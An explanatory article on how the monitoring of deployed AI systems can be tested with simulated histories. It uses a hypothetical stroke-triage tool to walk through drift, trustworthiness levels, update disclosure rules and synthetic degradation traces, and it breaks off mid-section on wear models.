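# Testing by simulation how deployed AI systems are monitored for trustworthiness

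## What is monitored after an AI system is deployed, and why test the monitoring by simulation?

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after people have started using it for real work. Developers test most systems before release, but a system can change after testing, and so can the people, data and equipment around it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any tracking, evaluation or data collection as monitoring, whether continuous or periodic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. A monitoring scheme can itself be badly designed. Engineers can look for its flaws by running it on artificial histories of a system, in which they know what went wrong and when because they put the failures there.

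### A stroke triage tool in use

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool for emergency stroke triage. The software takes in brain scans, maps of blood flow, a stroke score, the time since symptoms began and the patient's age. It then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialised stroke centre, or monitoring and re-evaluating them. Emergency doctors have no time to study the model behind the recommendation, so they rely on months of experience to judge when the tool is likely to be right.

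The tool can get worse slowly. For example, its share of correct recommendations might fall by a fraction of a percentage point each month as the local population ages and ambulance crews refer a somewhat different mix of patients. This gradual loss of quality is called degradation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, calls it model performance decay.

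A shock is a sudden change in quality, temporary or lasting, caused by a fault or an outside event. In Ferrario and Hatherley's story, the hospital network upgrades the firmware of its CT scanners, so the model receives images that differ from its training images. The false positive rate shifts only slightly, but a worse upgrade could suddenly and severely degrade the tool's performance.

The provider responds with an update, a deliberate change to the model or the system around it. It retrains the model on recent cases and recalibrates the decision threshold. The tool becomes slightly better overall at separating patients who have the condition from those who do not. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its recommendations for borderline cases flip more often between "treat" and "transfer". Ferrario and Hatherley then imagine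 a junior doctor who, four days after the update, keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to the stroke centre. The provider can show that the tool met its requirements throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that this doctor knew the tool had changed. An update can therefore improve overall performance and still cause harm, which monitoring will miss if it assumes that every update is an improvement.

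### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the correct answers. Write $x$ for the inputs about a patient and $y$ for the correct answer, here simply whether the patient needs a transfer. The joint distribution of the two can be split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Data drift is a change in $p(x)$, the mix of inputs. If the hospital begins to receive more patients over 80, but the right decision for a given scan and history has not changed, only the inputs have drifted. The model may perform well or badly on these patients, depending on how much it learned about them.

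A change in $p(y)$ is a change in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the tool flags 90% of patients who need a transfer and 10% of those who do not. If one patient in ten needs a transfer, half of its flags are correct. If a new ambulance policy brings in more patients with harmless conditions, so that only one in twenty needs a transfer, about a third of its flags are correct, even though the model and its error rates for each group are unchanged.

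Concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between the input $x$ and the correct output $y$. For example, a new treatment might extend the time after a stroke when removing a clot still helps. Patients whom doctors would rightly have kept under observation last year would now need a transfer, even though their scans look the same.

Terms for drift are used inconsistently. Naveed and colleagues define label drift as a shift in the model's predictions and equate it with "prior probability shift", which statisticians normally use for a change in the true frequencies $p(y)$. But an update to the model can change its predictions while the patients stay the same. A single event can also fit more than one category. Ferrario and Hatherley class the scanner upgrade as a change in inputs, but if the same pattern of pixels now corresponds to a different state of the brain, the relation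 between the image and the brain state has changed too.

Data drift is comparatively easy to measure, because a hospital can compare this month's scans with last year's without knowing any correct answers. Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs, and a monitor that tracks only inputs will then raise no alarm. The same monitor may raise many alarms over changes in the patient mix that don't worsen the tool's performance.

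### Trustworthiness, accuracy and trust

For monitoring, trustworthiness means how far a system meets stated requirements in its context of use. These usually include accuracy, robustness, fairness, security and human oversight. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish trustworthiness from reliability, which is a system's continued correct operation under expected conditions. Reliability is one part of trustworthiness, along with others such as transparency, privacy and accountability. The triage tool could remain accurate even as its errors become concentrated among patients over 75, its logs stop recording, or doctors stop questioning its output. Ferrario and Hatherley list the requirements, and how each is measured, in a trustworthiness profile. A stated rule then assigns one of a few ordered levels based on the profile.

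Somebody has to choose the requirements a system is monitored against, and that choice can determine whether the system passes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it produced false positives at different rates for Black and white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, another notion of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race. More frequent measurement would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. In practice, monitoring leans towards requirements that are easier to specify. Naveed and colleagues found that performance and drift receive much more attention,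 and have more mature monitoring methods, than fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

None of this measures how much people trust a system. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish actual trustworthiness, a property of the system, from perceived trustworthiness, one person's estimate of that property at a given time. Doctors may keep trusting the triage tool for months after it has deteriorated, or stop trusting a sound one after a single memorable error. Opinion surveys measure perceived trustworthiness. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That figure is not evidence about whether a particular hospital's tool still works.

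### What a monitor consists of, and how it goes wrong

A monitor consists of a set of measurements, their cadence and an alarm rule. The cadence is how often and on what schedule somebody measures each requirement. For the triage tool, the hospital might compare incoming scans with the training images every day, count transfer recommendations by age group every week, and have a neurologist check 100 cases every month. The alarm rule defines which results call for action, such as a monthly accuracy below 88%. Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) also lists what the records should include for outsiders to be able to check them: the levels measured at each date, the cadence, the indicators and triggers for drift, the history of incidents, and the version of the system in use.

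Any of these parts can cause the monitoring to fail. If the hospital reviews cases once a quarter, a fault that appears and disappears within ten days may fall entirely between two reviews. The monitoring can also measure the wrong thing. According to *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a systematic review, checks on a running system may miss the original problem or pick up only a later symptom of it. The review cites a simulated case in which a sensor drifted and its bad data affected a model's training before any correction was made.

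Alarms can be late or false. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the first alarm for it. A rule that averages the last six months of results will lengthen this delay, because five good months dilute one bad one. A false alarm is one raised when nothing relevant has changed. If the hospital checks 20 measures every week and each has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by accident, staff will receive about ten false alarms a year from a tool that is working properly. Wider limits would reduce that number but lengthen the detection delay. Ferrario and Hatherley add that fixed limits are often inadequate where conditions keep changing, and that designing limits that adapt to time and context remains an open problem.

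So the monitor needs testing as much as the tool does. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when one AI model checks another. They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor uses noisy, incomplete observations to estimate the risk that a system is violating a requirement. On that view, a monitor has error rates that its designers ought to know.

### How immature the practice is

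Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Drawing on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, they describe "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" for monitoring as nascent. Even for functionality, the most familiar category, practitioners lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for deviation and good sets of correct answers. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another that nobody knew what was supposed to happen after an anomaly was found.

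Rao and colleagues leave open the question of how often to monitor a deployed system. Participants asked what the right cadence is, whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether the calendar or particular events should prompt a new measurement. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's web summary of the document, also lists the question. This is evidence about opinion, since it comes from anonymous remarks in workshop notes and excerpts from papers. Rao and colleagues did not measure how well existing monitors perform. But if well-tested rules for cadence were in common use, some participants would probably have named them.

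*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends continuous automated monitoring for claims about the fastest-changing parts of a system. It recommends that the schedule also depend on risk, uncertainty and the required level of assurance. This is a sensible way to rank measurements by urgency, but it is not specific enough for a hospital to decide whether to check 100 cases a month or 25 a week.

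European law leaves much of that choice to the provider. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented monitoring system, proportionate to the technology and its risks, that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These replace the August 2026 date given by Papakonstantinou and colleagues. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, but the article has little practical effect until the rules that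 classify systems as high-risk apply.

### Why simulate

The reason to test a monitor by simulation is that the more obvious method, installing it and waiting, faces obstacles. Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, but they do not argue for simulation themselves.

Real failures are rare. The triage tool went through one scanner upgrade in eight months. A researcher needs around 100 such shocks to estimate, give or take ten percentage points, what share of them a monitor catches within two weeks. No single hospital will have that many in a working lifetime.

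After deployment, correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a description quoted by Rao and colleagues. If doctors keep a patient under observation and the patient goes home without another scan, nobody learns whether a transfer would have been better. The tool's own recommendation also helps to decide who gets further tests, so the gaps are not random. Engineers use substitutes such as drift in the inputs, but without the correct answers they cannot check how well a substitute tracks the errors they care about.

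Each system also has only one history, so once the hospital has installed the update, nobody can observe the same patients over the same months without it. An analyst can drop entries from a weekly record to see what monthly checks would have shown, but cannot recover what happened between the weekly checks.

The most serious problem is that the system's true performance is unknown even when the correct answers are available. Suppose the tool's true accuracy is 92% and a neurologist checks 100 randomly chosen cases. Chance alone will often produce a result anywhere from 87% to 97%. A result of 88% might mean that the tool has deteriorated or that the sample was unlucky. The hospital has no independent record of the tool's true accuracy, so it cannot say with confidence whether an alarm at 88% was right.

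In a simulation, the designer knows the true state because they set it. They might specify an accuracy of 92% for 30 weeks and 86% from then on, and have a computer draw the noisy results that a neurologist checking 100 cases a month would have obtained. These results form a synthetic trace, an artificial history of a system's measurements generated from stated assumptions. The designer applies the alarm rule to the trace, counts an alarm before week 30 as false, and records the delay in weeks for a later one. Repeating this a few thousand times with fresh noise shows how often false alarms occur and how long delays tend to be. Running the same underlying histories with 25 cases a week instead of 100 a month isolates the effect of how often cases are checked, which no hospital could do with its own past.

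*A Methodology for Auditable Trustworthiness Levels in AI Lifecycle Governance* (Ferrario, 2026) uses simulation to illustrate a method for assigning and tracking trustworthiness levels. Its synthetic traces include degradation, shocks and updates, with different requirements measured at different intervals. The paper also uses the traces to compare systems. Because the designer of such traces decides how and when the system fails, a thousand simulated scanner faults can reveal a good deal about a monitor but can't show how often real scanners fail.

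## How can measurements be turned into a level of trustworthiness?

A monitor produces numbers, such as the triage tool's accuracy in May or its error rate among patients over 75. The hospital then has to use them to decide whether to keep using the tool, investigate it or switch it off. Ferrario's framework first converts the numbers into one of a few ordered grades, so that the hospital doesn't have to reconsider its decision every month because one number changed slightly.

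The framework started in philosophy. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) asked when an AI system that engineers keep retraining is still the same system. On this account, it is the same system on two dates if its technical function, commitments and level of trustworthiness are the same on both. A commitment might be to keep accuracy above 90%, or to hold false positive rates to at most 7.5% across demographic groups. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* applied the idea to EU law, under which a "substantial modification" turns a high-risk system into a new one that needs its own conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements. Ferrario suggests that providers consider reassessment when the level of trustworthiness changes.

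### From a list of requirements to a level

Ferrario and Hatherley begin with the trustworthiness profile, a set of pairs:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(d_1, m_1), \dots, (d_n, m_n)\}.$$

Each $d_i$ is a requirement and each $m_i$ is the protocol for measuring it. For the triage tool, one pair could be accuracy and a monthly check of 100 randomly chosen cases by a neurologist. The protocol belongs in the profile because "accuracy" could also mean accuracy on the provider's own test set, which might be quite different. One requirement can also have several measures. Ferrario and Hatherley cite Rabanser and colleagues, who divide the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety and measure each in more than one way. Ferrario and Hatherley hold that no single method determines which metrics and thresholds are right, so the provider has to justify its choices case by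 case and document them in the conformity assessment.

On any date $t$, the results of these measurements form a vector:

$$\mathbf{m}(t) = (m_1(t), \dots, m_n(t)).$$

A level function $L$ then assigns every possible vector to one of $K$ levels, and the system's trustworthiness level on that date is

$$T(t) = L(\mathbf{m}(t)).$$

A plateau is a range of measurements that all receive the same level. As the tool ages, the measurements $\mathbf{m}(t)$ change while the rule $L$ that assigns levels stays fixed. A provider who could change $L$ without disclosing it could reverse a drop in level without changing the tool, so Ferrario's audit checklist includes evidence that each new level comes from the rule declared at the start.

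The numbers in the following small example are illustrative. The accuracy cutoffs of 0.68 and 0.90 come from a toy figure by Ferrario and Hatherley, and nobody has shown that they suit a stroke tool. Let $a$ be accuracy and $g$ the subgroup gap, here the difference in accuracy between patients over 75 and everyone else.

$$L(a,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a < 0.68,\\ 2 & \text{if } a \ge 0.68 \text{ and } (a < 0.90 \text{ or } g > 0.05),\\ 3 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

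Suppose a tool has an overall accuracy of 0.93 and an accuracy gap of 0.03 between patients over 75 and the others, which puts it at level 3. An update then widens the gap to 0.07 without changing overall accuracy. Because the gap now exceeds 0.05, the tool drops to level 2. If 30% of patients are over 75 and the tool does worse on them, its accuracy for that group has fallen from 90.9% to 88.1%, while its accuracy for the others has risen from 93.9% to 95.1%. These changes cancel out in the overall figure, so a monitor that tracked only overall accuracy would miss them.

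Under this rule, high accuracy can't make up for a wide gap. Ferrario is more permissive in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, where a temporary decline in one requirement could be tolerable if the others remain high. In *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, Stettinger describes the EU's seven requirements as "equally important, mutually supportive", which is hard to reconcile with letting accuracy compensate for unfairness. The formula $T(t) = L(\mathbf{m}(t))$ is compatible with both views, so whoever writes $L$ has to decide which trade-offs to allow.

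### Learning the rule from past judgments

Experts could write $L$ by hand. Ferrario and Hatherley also suggest learning it from past measurements and human judgments of what level each set of measurements deserved. Suppose a panel has graded ten past cases (again invented):

| Case | Accuracy | Subgroup gap | Panel's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 3 |
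| 4 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1 |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as "is accuracy below 0.68?" A program builds the tree by looking for questions that separate the panel's levels. A common measure of how mixed the levels in a group are is Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of cases in the group that the panel put at level $k$. It is zero when all the cases in a group have the same level, and 0.62 for the ten cases together.

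The program tries a cut between every pair of neighbouring values, for accuracy and for the gap, and keeps the one with the lowest average impurity on its two sides, weighted by the number of cases. The best first cut is at an accuracy of 0.68, halfway between cases 9 and 8, which lowers the average impurity to 0.375. The next best, at an accuracy of 0.76, lowers it to 0.476. The two cases below 0.68 are both at level 1. The program then repeats the search among the other eight cases and cuts at an accuracy of 0.90. Among the five cases above that, a cut at a gap of 0.05 separates the levels perfectly, and the program stops. The result is the same rule as in the worked example.

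A hospital manager can read such a tree. If the tool drops a level, anyone can follow the questions and find which measurement caused the drop. Ferrario's July 2026 methodology uses decision trees as a proof of concept because they are interpretable.

The boundaries are less precise than they look, though. The panel graded no cases with accuracy between 0.64 and 0.72, so any cutoff in that range would fit its judgments equally well. The software uses the midpoint, 0.68, by convention. A tool with an accuracy of 0.70 would be at level 2 because of that convention, not because of a judgment by the panel.

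The July 2026 methodology also adds two diagnostics, boundary margins and profile drift. A boundary margin is how far the current measurements are from the nearest point at which the level would change. Profile drift is how far the measurements have moved from an earlier reference. (Elsewhere in the monitoring literature, drift usually means a change in the data, but here it means a change in the system's own scores.) In the worked example, a tool at (0.93, 0.03) could lose 0.03 in accuracy or gain 0.02 in the gap before reaching an edge. If it moves to (0.905, 0.03), it is still at level 3 but has lost most of its margin on accuracy. A tool that moves from (0.91, 0.03) to (0.97, 0.03) has drifted further but is safer than before. More drift therefore doesn't always mean a smaller margin, so a hospital would want to see both diagnostics next to the level.

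### Who supplies the labels

Because the tree reproduces the panel's judgments, its boundaries are only as good as those judgments. If a more lenient panel had changed just one of the ten grades in the table, putting case 4 at level 3, the cut on the subgroup gap would have moved from 0.05 to 0.07. The update that widened the gap to 0.07 would then no longer have lowered the tool's level.

The provider has a motive to be lenient. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario observes that providers may exploit vague rules to avoid reassessment, which is expensive and disrupts their operations. He proposes that the provider explain how it derived the level function and describe the training data in detail. Outsiders could then spot a lenient boundary, but they would have no power to change it.

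The July 2026 methodology puts labelling at the design stage. It also assigns people responsibility for designing the protocol, validating it, monitoring the system and reassessing it, with control gates along the way. Requiring the provider to fix the grades before deployment offers some protection, because the provider can't soften them after a month of poor results. But the tool has no operating history before deployment, so the panel has to grade test results, records of similar tools or hypothetical cases.

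Honest experts may also disagree. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, a participant from defence surveillance treated correctness as statistical: the system keeps trying until its output is within an acceptable margin of error, and a monitor checks for drift from the acceptable distribution. The study contrasts this with an engineering view that random behaviour should be constrained as much as possible. Two people with these views could easily give different grades to a tool that is right 93% of the time and gives inconsistent answers on borderline scans. If their labels are combined in one table, the tree will contain a compromise that neither would defend. It would be more informative to have clinicians, engineers and patient representatives grade the same cases separately and to publish the cases on which they disagree.

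### Steps or a smooth scale

Ferrario and Hatherley rejected a smooth curve from accuracy to trustworthiness. They argue that small fluctuations near a transition point would repeatedly change the assessed level and trigger needless reassessments. With discrete levels, small changes within a level have no effect, and crossing into another level is a clear event that someone has to deal with. Ferrario compares levels to the Euro NCAP star ratings for cars, which condense many safety checks into one grade. Regulators and hospitals make discrete decisions in any case, such as whether to withdraw a triage tool.

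There is also a logical argument for levels. In Ferrario's 2025 paper, "the same" must be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Comparisons by distance break this rule. If "the same" meant "within two percentage points", a tool with 90% accuracy would be the same as one with 92%, and the 92% tool would be the same as one with 94%, but the 90% and 94% tools would be different. Being at the same level is always transitive.

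A step function is least stable at a hard boundary, which weakens the stability argument for using one. Suppose a tool's true accuracy is exactly at the 0.90 boundary and its subgroup gap stays narrow. In a monthly sample of 100 cases, its measured accuracy will fall below 0.90 about 42% of the time by chance. Its level will therefore differ from the previous month's about half the time, although the tool hasn't changed. A smooth score would move by a small amount each month, and would cause repeated reassessments only if somebody chooses to reassess the system every time the score moves.

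In the 2025 paper, Ferrario responded to a related worry, that AI systems would flicker in and out of existence as their levels changed. Ferrario replied that designers can define the level function so that it is stable under small variations. This is possible away from the boundaries between levels, but any function with two or more levels has at least one boundary, and a slowly degrading tool will cross each boundary on the way down.

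Smooth scores have a different flaw, which is that they can stay high when one measurement is very bad. *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (2026) proposes a smooth score for neural networks that compute with physical hardware. It rates each output's confidence, noise, drift and freshness from 0 to 1, then takes a weighted average of confidence, freshness, 1 minus noise and 1 minus drift. The score takes little enough computation to run on small devices after every output. But with equal weights, an output with perfect confidence and freshness, no noise and the worst possible drift still scores 0.75. A decision tree can prevent this by letting a single bad measurement lower the level. This is a better reason than stability to prefer levels, although a designer could get the same effect by adding a hard limit on drift to the smooth score.

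Two common engineering remedies would reduce the flickering. The first is to lower the level only after two consecutive months below 0.90. A tool with a true accuracy of 0.93 would then almost never drop by accident, because the chance of a reading below 0.90 is about 9% in a single month and less than 1% in both months of a given pair. However, the hospital would learn of a real decline at least a month later. The second remedy is to use separate thresholds for falling and rising, as a thermostat does. The tool might fall to level 2 when its accuracy drops below 0.88 and return to level 3 only when its accuracy reaches 0.92.

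Both remedies change the framework, because the level no longer depends only on the current measurements. Under the thermostat rule, two tools that both measure 0.90 today can be at different levels because one came down from 0.95 and the other came up from 0.85. On Ferrario's criterion they would then count as different systems. Ferrario also distinguishes a temporary decline, which may be tolerable, from a sustained one, but $L(\mathbf{m}(t))$ cannot separate them using one date's measurements. Designers can solve this by adding earlier readings or the previous level to the vector, but an auditor would then need those earlier values to check today's level.

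### Disclosing changes that leave the level alone

A tool can change in ways that matter to its users without leaving its plateau. Ferrario and Hatherley are mainly concerned with what Hatherley calls update opacity, in which experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version on the same input. Announcing every update would bury doctors in notices, and announcing none would leave them relying on habits formed with an older version. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold:

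$$\text{if } \Delta(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)) > \varepsilon, \text{ disclose the update.}$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of deployment, $t_i$ is the date of the update, and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two sets of measurements are. The simplest choice is the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all the measurements. The threshold $\varepsilon$ must lie strictly inside the plateau, so that disclosure happens before the level changes.

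In the worked example, a tool deployed at (0.93, 0.03) is 0.02 from the nearest edge, so $\varepsilon$ could be 0.015. An update to (0.94, 0.04) changes accuracy and the gap by 0.01 each, a total distance of 0.02. This is more than $\varepsilon$, so the provider has to disclose the update even though the tool is still at level 3. Improvements count too, which makes sense because a doctor's habits can be out of date whether the tool has become better or worse. Ferrario and Hatherley also allow for measurements on different scales, which the provider would first have to normalise and weight.

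Measuring from deployment detects slow, cumulative change. If each update raises accuracy by half a percentage point, the fourth brings the total to 0.02 and triggers disclosure, whereas a comparison with the previous version never would. But a fixed baseline can miss a large change. Suppose an update takes the tool to (0.96, 0.03), the provider discloses it, and doctors work with that version for a year. If the next update returns the tool to (0.93, 0.03), its distance from the baseline is zero and the rule requires no notice, even though accuracy has dropped three percentage points from the version the doctors were using. The rule would require disclosure of this drop if it also compared each update with the last disclosed version.

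Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke-triage story is meant to illustrate the rule. The tool has been at the highest level since deployment. After a scanner upgrade, the provider retrains it on data containing a disproportionate number of post-upgrade scans, which changes how much weight the model gives to the maps of blood flow. Its overall AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, improves slightly. Its recommendations for elderly and borderline patients also shift, and experienced staff notice a different pattern of alerts at night, but neither change affects the tool's level.

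In their account, the update crosses the disclosure threshold, so the triage software shows a banner with the update's date and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One click opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Auditors get a fuller log. The hospital acknowledges the notice, so that after an accident such as the one with the junior doctor, investigators can establish who knew about the change. If the update had fallen below the threshold, the provider would be on record as responsible for classing it as minor.

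Whether the banner appears depends on what the profile measures. Suppose it contains only AUROC and calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and observed risks. If an update raises AUROC from 0.910 to 0.915 and calibration doesn't change, the distance is 0.005. This is below a threshold of 0.015, so the doctors aren't told about the update. If the profile also includes the share of patients over 75 for whom the tool recommends a transfer, and this share rises from 22% to 30%, the distance becomes 0.085 and the provider has to disclose the update. Ferrario and Hatherley assume that the threshold is crossed, but the measures they mention as satisfactory in the story, overall discrimination and calibration, would not have crossed it.

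Even a profile with subgroups can miss the flips between "treat" and "transfer". If the old and new versions each recommend a transfer for 200 of the same 1,000 patients, but 30 patients have left that group and 30 others have joined it, the transfer rate is 20% in both versions. It therefore adds nothing to the distance, although 60 patients would receive different advice. Because the rule compares summary figures, it can miss update opacity, which concerns different outputs for the same input. To capture these differences, the provider would have to run both versions on the same cases and include their rate of disagreement in the profile.

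### What one level leaves out

Two tools can reach the same level for unrelated reasons. In the worked example, a tool with 70% accuracy and no subgroup gap is at level 2, as is a tool with 97% accuracy and a gap of 0.06. The first needs a better model, while the second needs attention to older patients. In a similar case in Ferrario's 2025 paper, two parcel-sorting robots that use different models count as identical because their levels are equal, even if their accuracy, reliability and safety differ. The managers in the story, who pay different amounts to maintain the robots, find this difficult to accept. A level can also hide how bad a problem is. A tool with an accuracy of 0.93 and a gap of 0.20 is still at level 2, because no gap, however wide, leads to level 1 under the example's rule. If 30% of patients are over 75, that tool would be right for only 79% of these older patients.

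Measurements may also be missing. The function $L$ needs a value for every requirement, but hospitals measure different requirements on different schedules, and a privacy rule may prevent them from recording age at all. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes a different kind of audit, which checks whether a system treats records as the same when its own stated rules require it to. These audits can end in pass, fail or indeterminate, and an indeterminate result never counts as a pass. The same principle would work for levels. With an accuracy of 0.60, the tool in the example is at level 1 whatever the gap is. With an accuracy of 0.93 and an unknown gap, it could be at level 2 or 3, and the record should show both possibilities.

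Some objections concern what belongs in a profile. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that observed behaviour isn't enough, because trustworthiness also depends on how an AI system reaches its decisions. A triage model might recommend the right transfers because it has learned which scanner the hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would be very accurate until the hospital moved the scanner. A provider could test for this by altering the scanner information and seeing whether the recommendations change, but only if someone had thought to require it.

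Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, objects to treating trustworthiness as a property of the AI system when the companies behind it should answer for it. The triage tool can be at level 3 while its provider withholds reports of faults. The framework can partly meet this objection, since a profile can include requirements about the provider's conduct, such as how many days it may take to tell the hospital about a fault after learning of it.

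## How are degradation, shocks and updates simulated?

A level function grades the measurements from one date, but to test a monitor, engineers need months of measurements from a system whose true condition they know throughout. They can produce these measurements in four ways, which differ in how much of the real system and its surroundings each one keeps.

### Four methods

The easiest method is to generate the trace from equations. A number stands for the triage tool's accuracy and a rule changes it each week, so the simulation needs no real tool or patients. The designer sets the rule and its parameters, such as a loss of 0.004 a week, and the computer varies the random events. This method can produce thousands of traces quickly, but everything in them follows from the designer's assumptions.

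Another method replays real records through a real model and alters them from a chosen date. A hospital could take last year's scans, for which it now has the correct answers, and blur every scan from June onwards. Only the blur would change, while the patients, their order and the correct answers would stay the same. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, did something similar on a small scale for the US Navy, which wants software to track activity on carrier decks. They rotated images of digits by known angles. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees got every image right at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% right at 90 to 120 degrees. Because the researchers knew how far the images had moved from the training data, they could confirm that their warning signal grew with the distance.

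The system then retrained itself as the rotation increased. Retraining made no significant difference when the images changed quickly, but it kept accuracy up well beyond the original training range when they changed slowly. A designer should therefore vary the speed of change. However, the experiment doesn't show at what speed retraining stops working, because the "quick" trials moved by 10 degrees a step, which falls within the 5 to 20 degrees used in the "slow" ones.

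Replayed records do not change in response to the tool. If the tool recommends keeping a patient under observation but the patient was actually transferred, the record contains only the outcome of the transfer.

A third method injects faults into a running test copy of the system. An engineer introduces one fault at a time, for example by disconnecting the blood-flow maps or sending patients' ages in months instead of years, and otherwise keeps the software, its version and its connections unchanged. This tests things that equations leave out, such as whether the alarm reaches the person on duty. The engineer knows when the fault began, but must still run cases with known answers through the copy to measure how much the fault reduced accuracy.

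Simulated users or environments can respond to the tool. Simulated doctors might follow 95% of its recommendations until they see a serious error, and 70% after that. The designer sets the rules of behaviour, and the interaction produces the history. Such a simulation can include a failure of human oversight in which doctors stop checking a tool whose accuracy hasn't changed. Goodman and colleagues' design includes a "world model", a simulated environment trained on early data that generates the images the system is likely to receive later. Engineers could run the whole system on these images to estimate when it will fail. In some experiments, the researchers used real data instead of the world model so that the model's errors would not distort the results. They left testing its predictions for later work.

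### A generator, term by term

A generator based on equations needs only a few terms. Let $q_t$ be the tool's true accuracy in week $t$ and $m_t$ its measured accuracy:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} - d_t - s_t + u_t, \qquad m_t = q_t + e_t.$$

Each week, the generator starts from the previous week's true accuracy, subtracts the gradual loss $d_t$ and any loss from a shock $s_t$, and adds the effect of any update $u_t$. For a temporary fault, $s_t$ is positive in the week the fault begins and negative by the same amount in the week it ends. The generator adds measurement noise $e_t$ last.

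The noise affects only the measurement. If a designer added it to $q_t$ by mistake, an unlucky sample in May would make the tool worse in June. The size of the noise depends on how many cases the hospital checks. If a neurologist checks 100 cases and the true accuracy is 0.90, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03, more than seven times a weekly loss of 0.004. With 25 cases, the standard deviation is 0.06. Designers can avoid impossible results, such as an accuracy of 103%, by drawing the number of correct cases at random instead of adding a noise term.

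The table below shows an illustrative 26-week trace with invented settings, before any noise is added. True accuracy starts at 0.940 and falls by 0.004 a week. An update in week 16 sets it to 0.930, after which the decline resumes. A fault in the data feed subtracts 0.25 in weeks 19 and 20 only. The boundaries between levels are 0.90 and 0.68, as in the earlier example, and the subgroup gap stays too narrow to affect the level.

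| Weeks | Event | True accuracy | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Gradual loss | 0.940 falling to 0.900 | 3 |
| 11 to 15 | Gradual loss continues | 0.896 falling to 0.880 | 2 |
| 16 to 18 | Update, then gradual loss | 0.930 falling to 0.922 | 3 |
| 19 and 20 | Data fault | 0.668, then 0.664 | 1 |
| 21 to 23 | Fault ends, gradual loss continues | 0.910 falling to 0.902 | 3 |
| 24 to 26 | Gradual loss continues | 0.898 falling to 0.890 | 2 |

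In the formula, $d_t$ is 0.004 every week. The update raises accuracy in week 16 from 0.876 to 0.93, so $u_{16} = 0.054$. The fault starts in week 19 ($s_{19} = 0.25$) and ends in week 21 ($s_{21} = -0.25$). The true level changes five times, and the number of these changes a monitor detects depends on which weeks it measures.

One fixed trace tests a monitor only once, so to estimate how often the monitor fails, the designer has to replace the fixed numbers with random ones. Reliability engineers worked out most of the necessary mathematics to study how and when machines fail.

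### Gradual loss as wear

*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) lists the Wiener, gamma and inverse Gaussian processes as the three random processes that engineers most often use for wear. The first two are enough to show what is at stake in the choice. *LAST-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to choose between degradation models with the help of published literature, gives their increments. Over a time step $\Delta t$, the loss is

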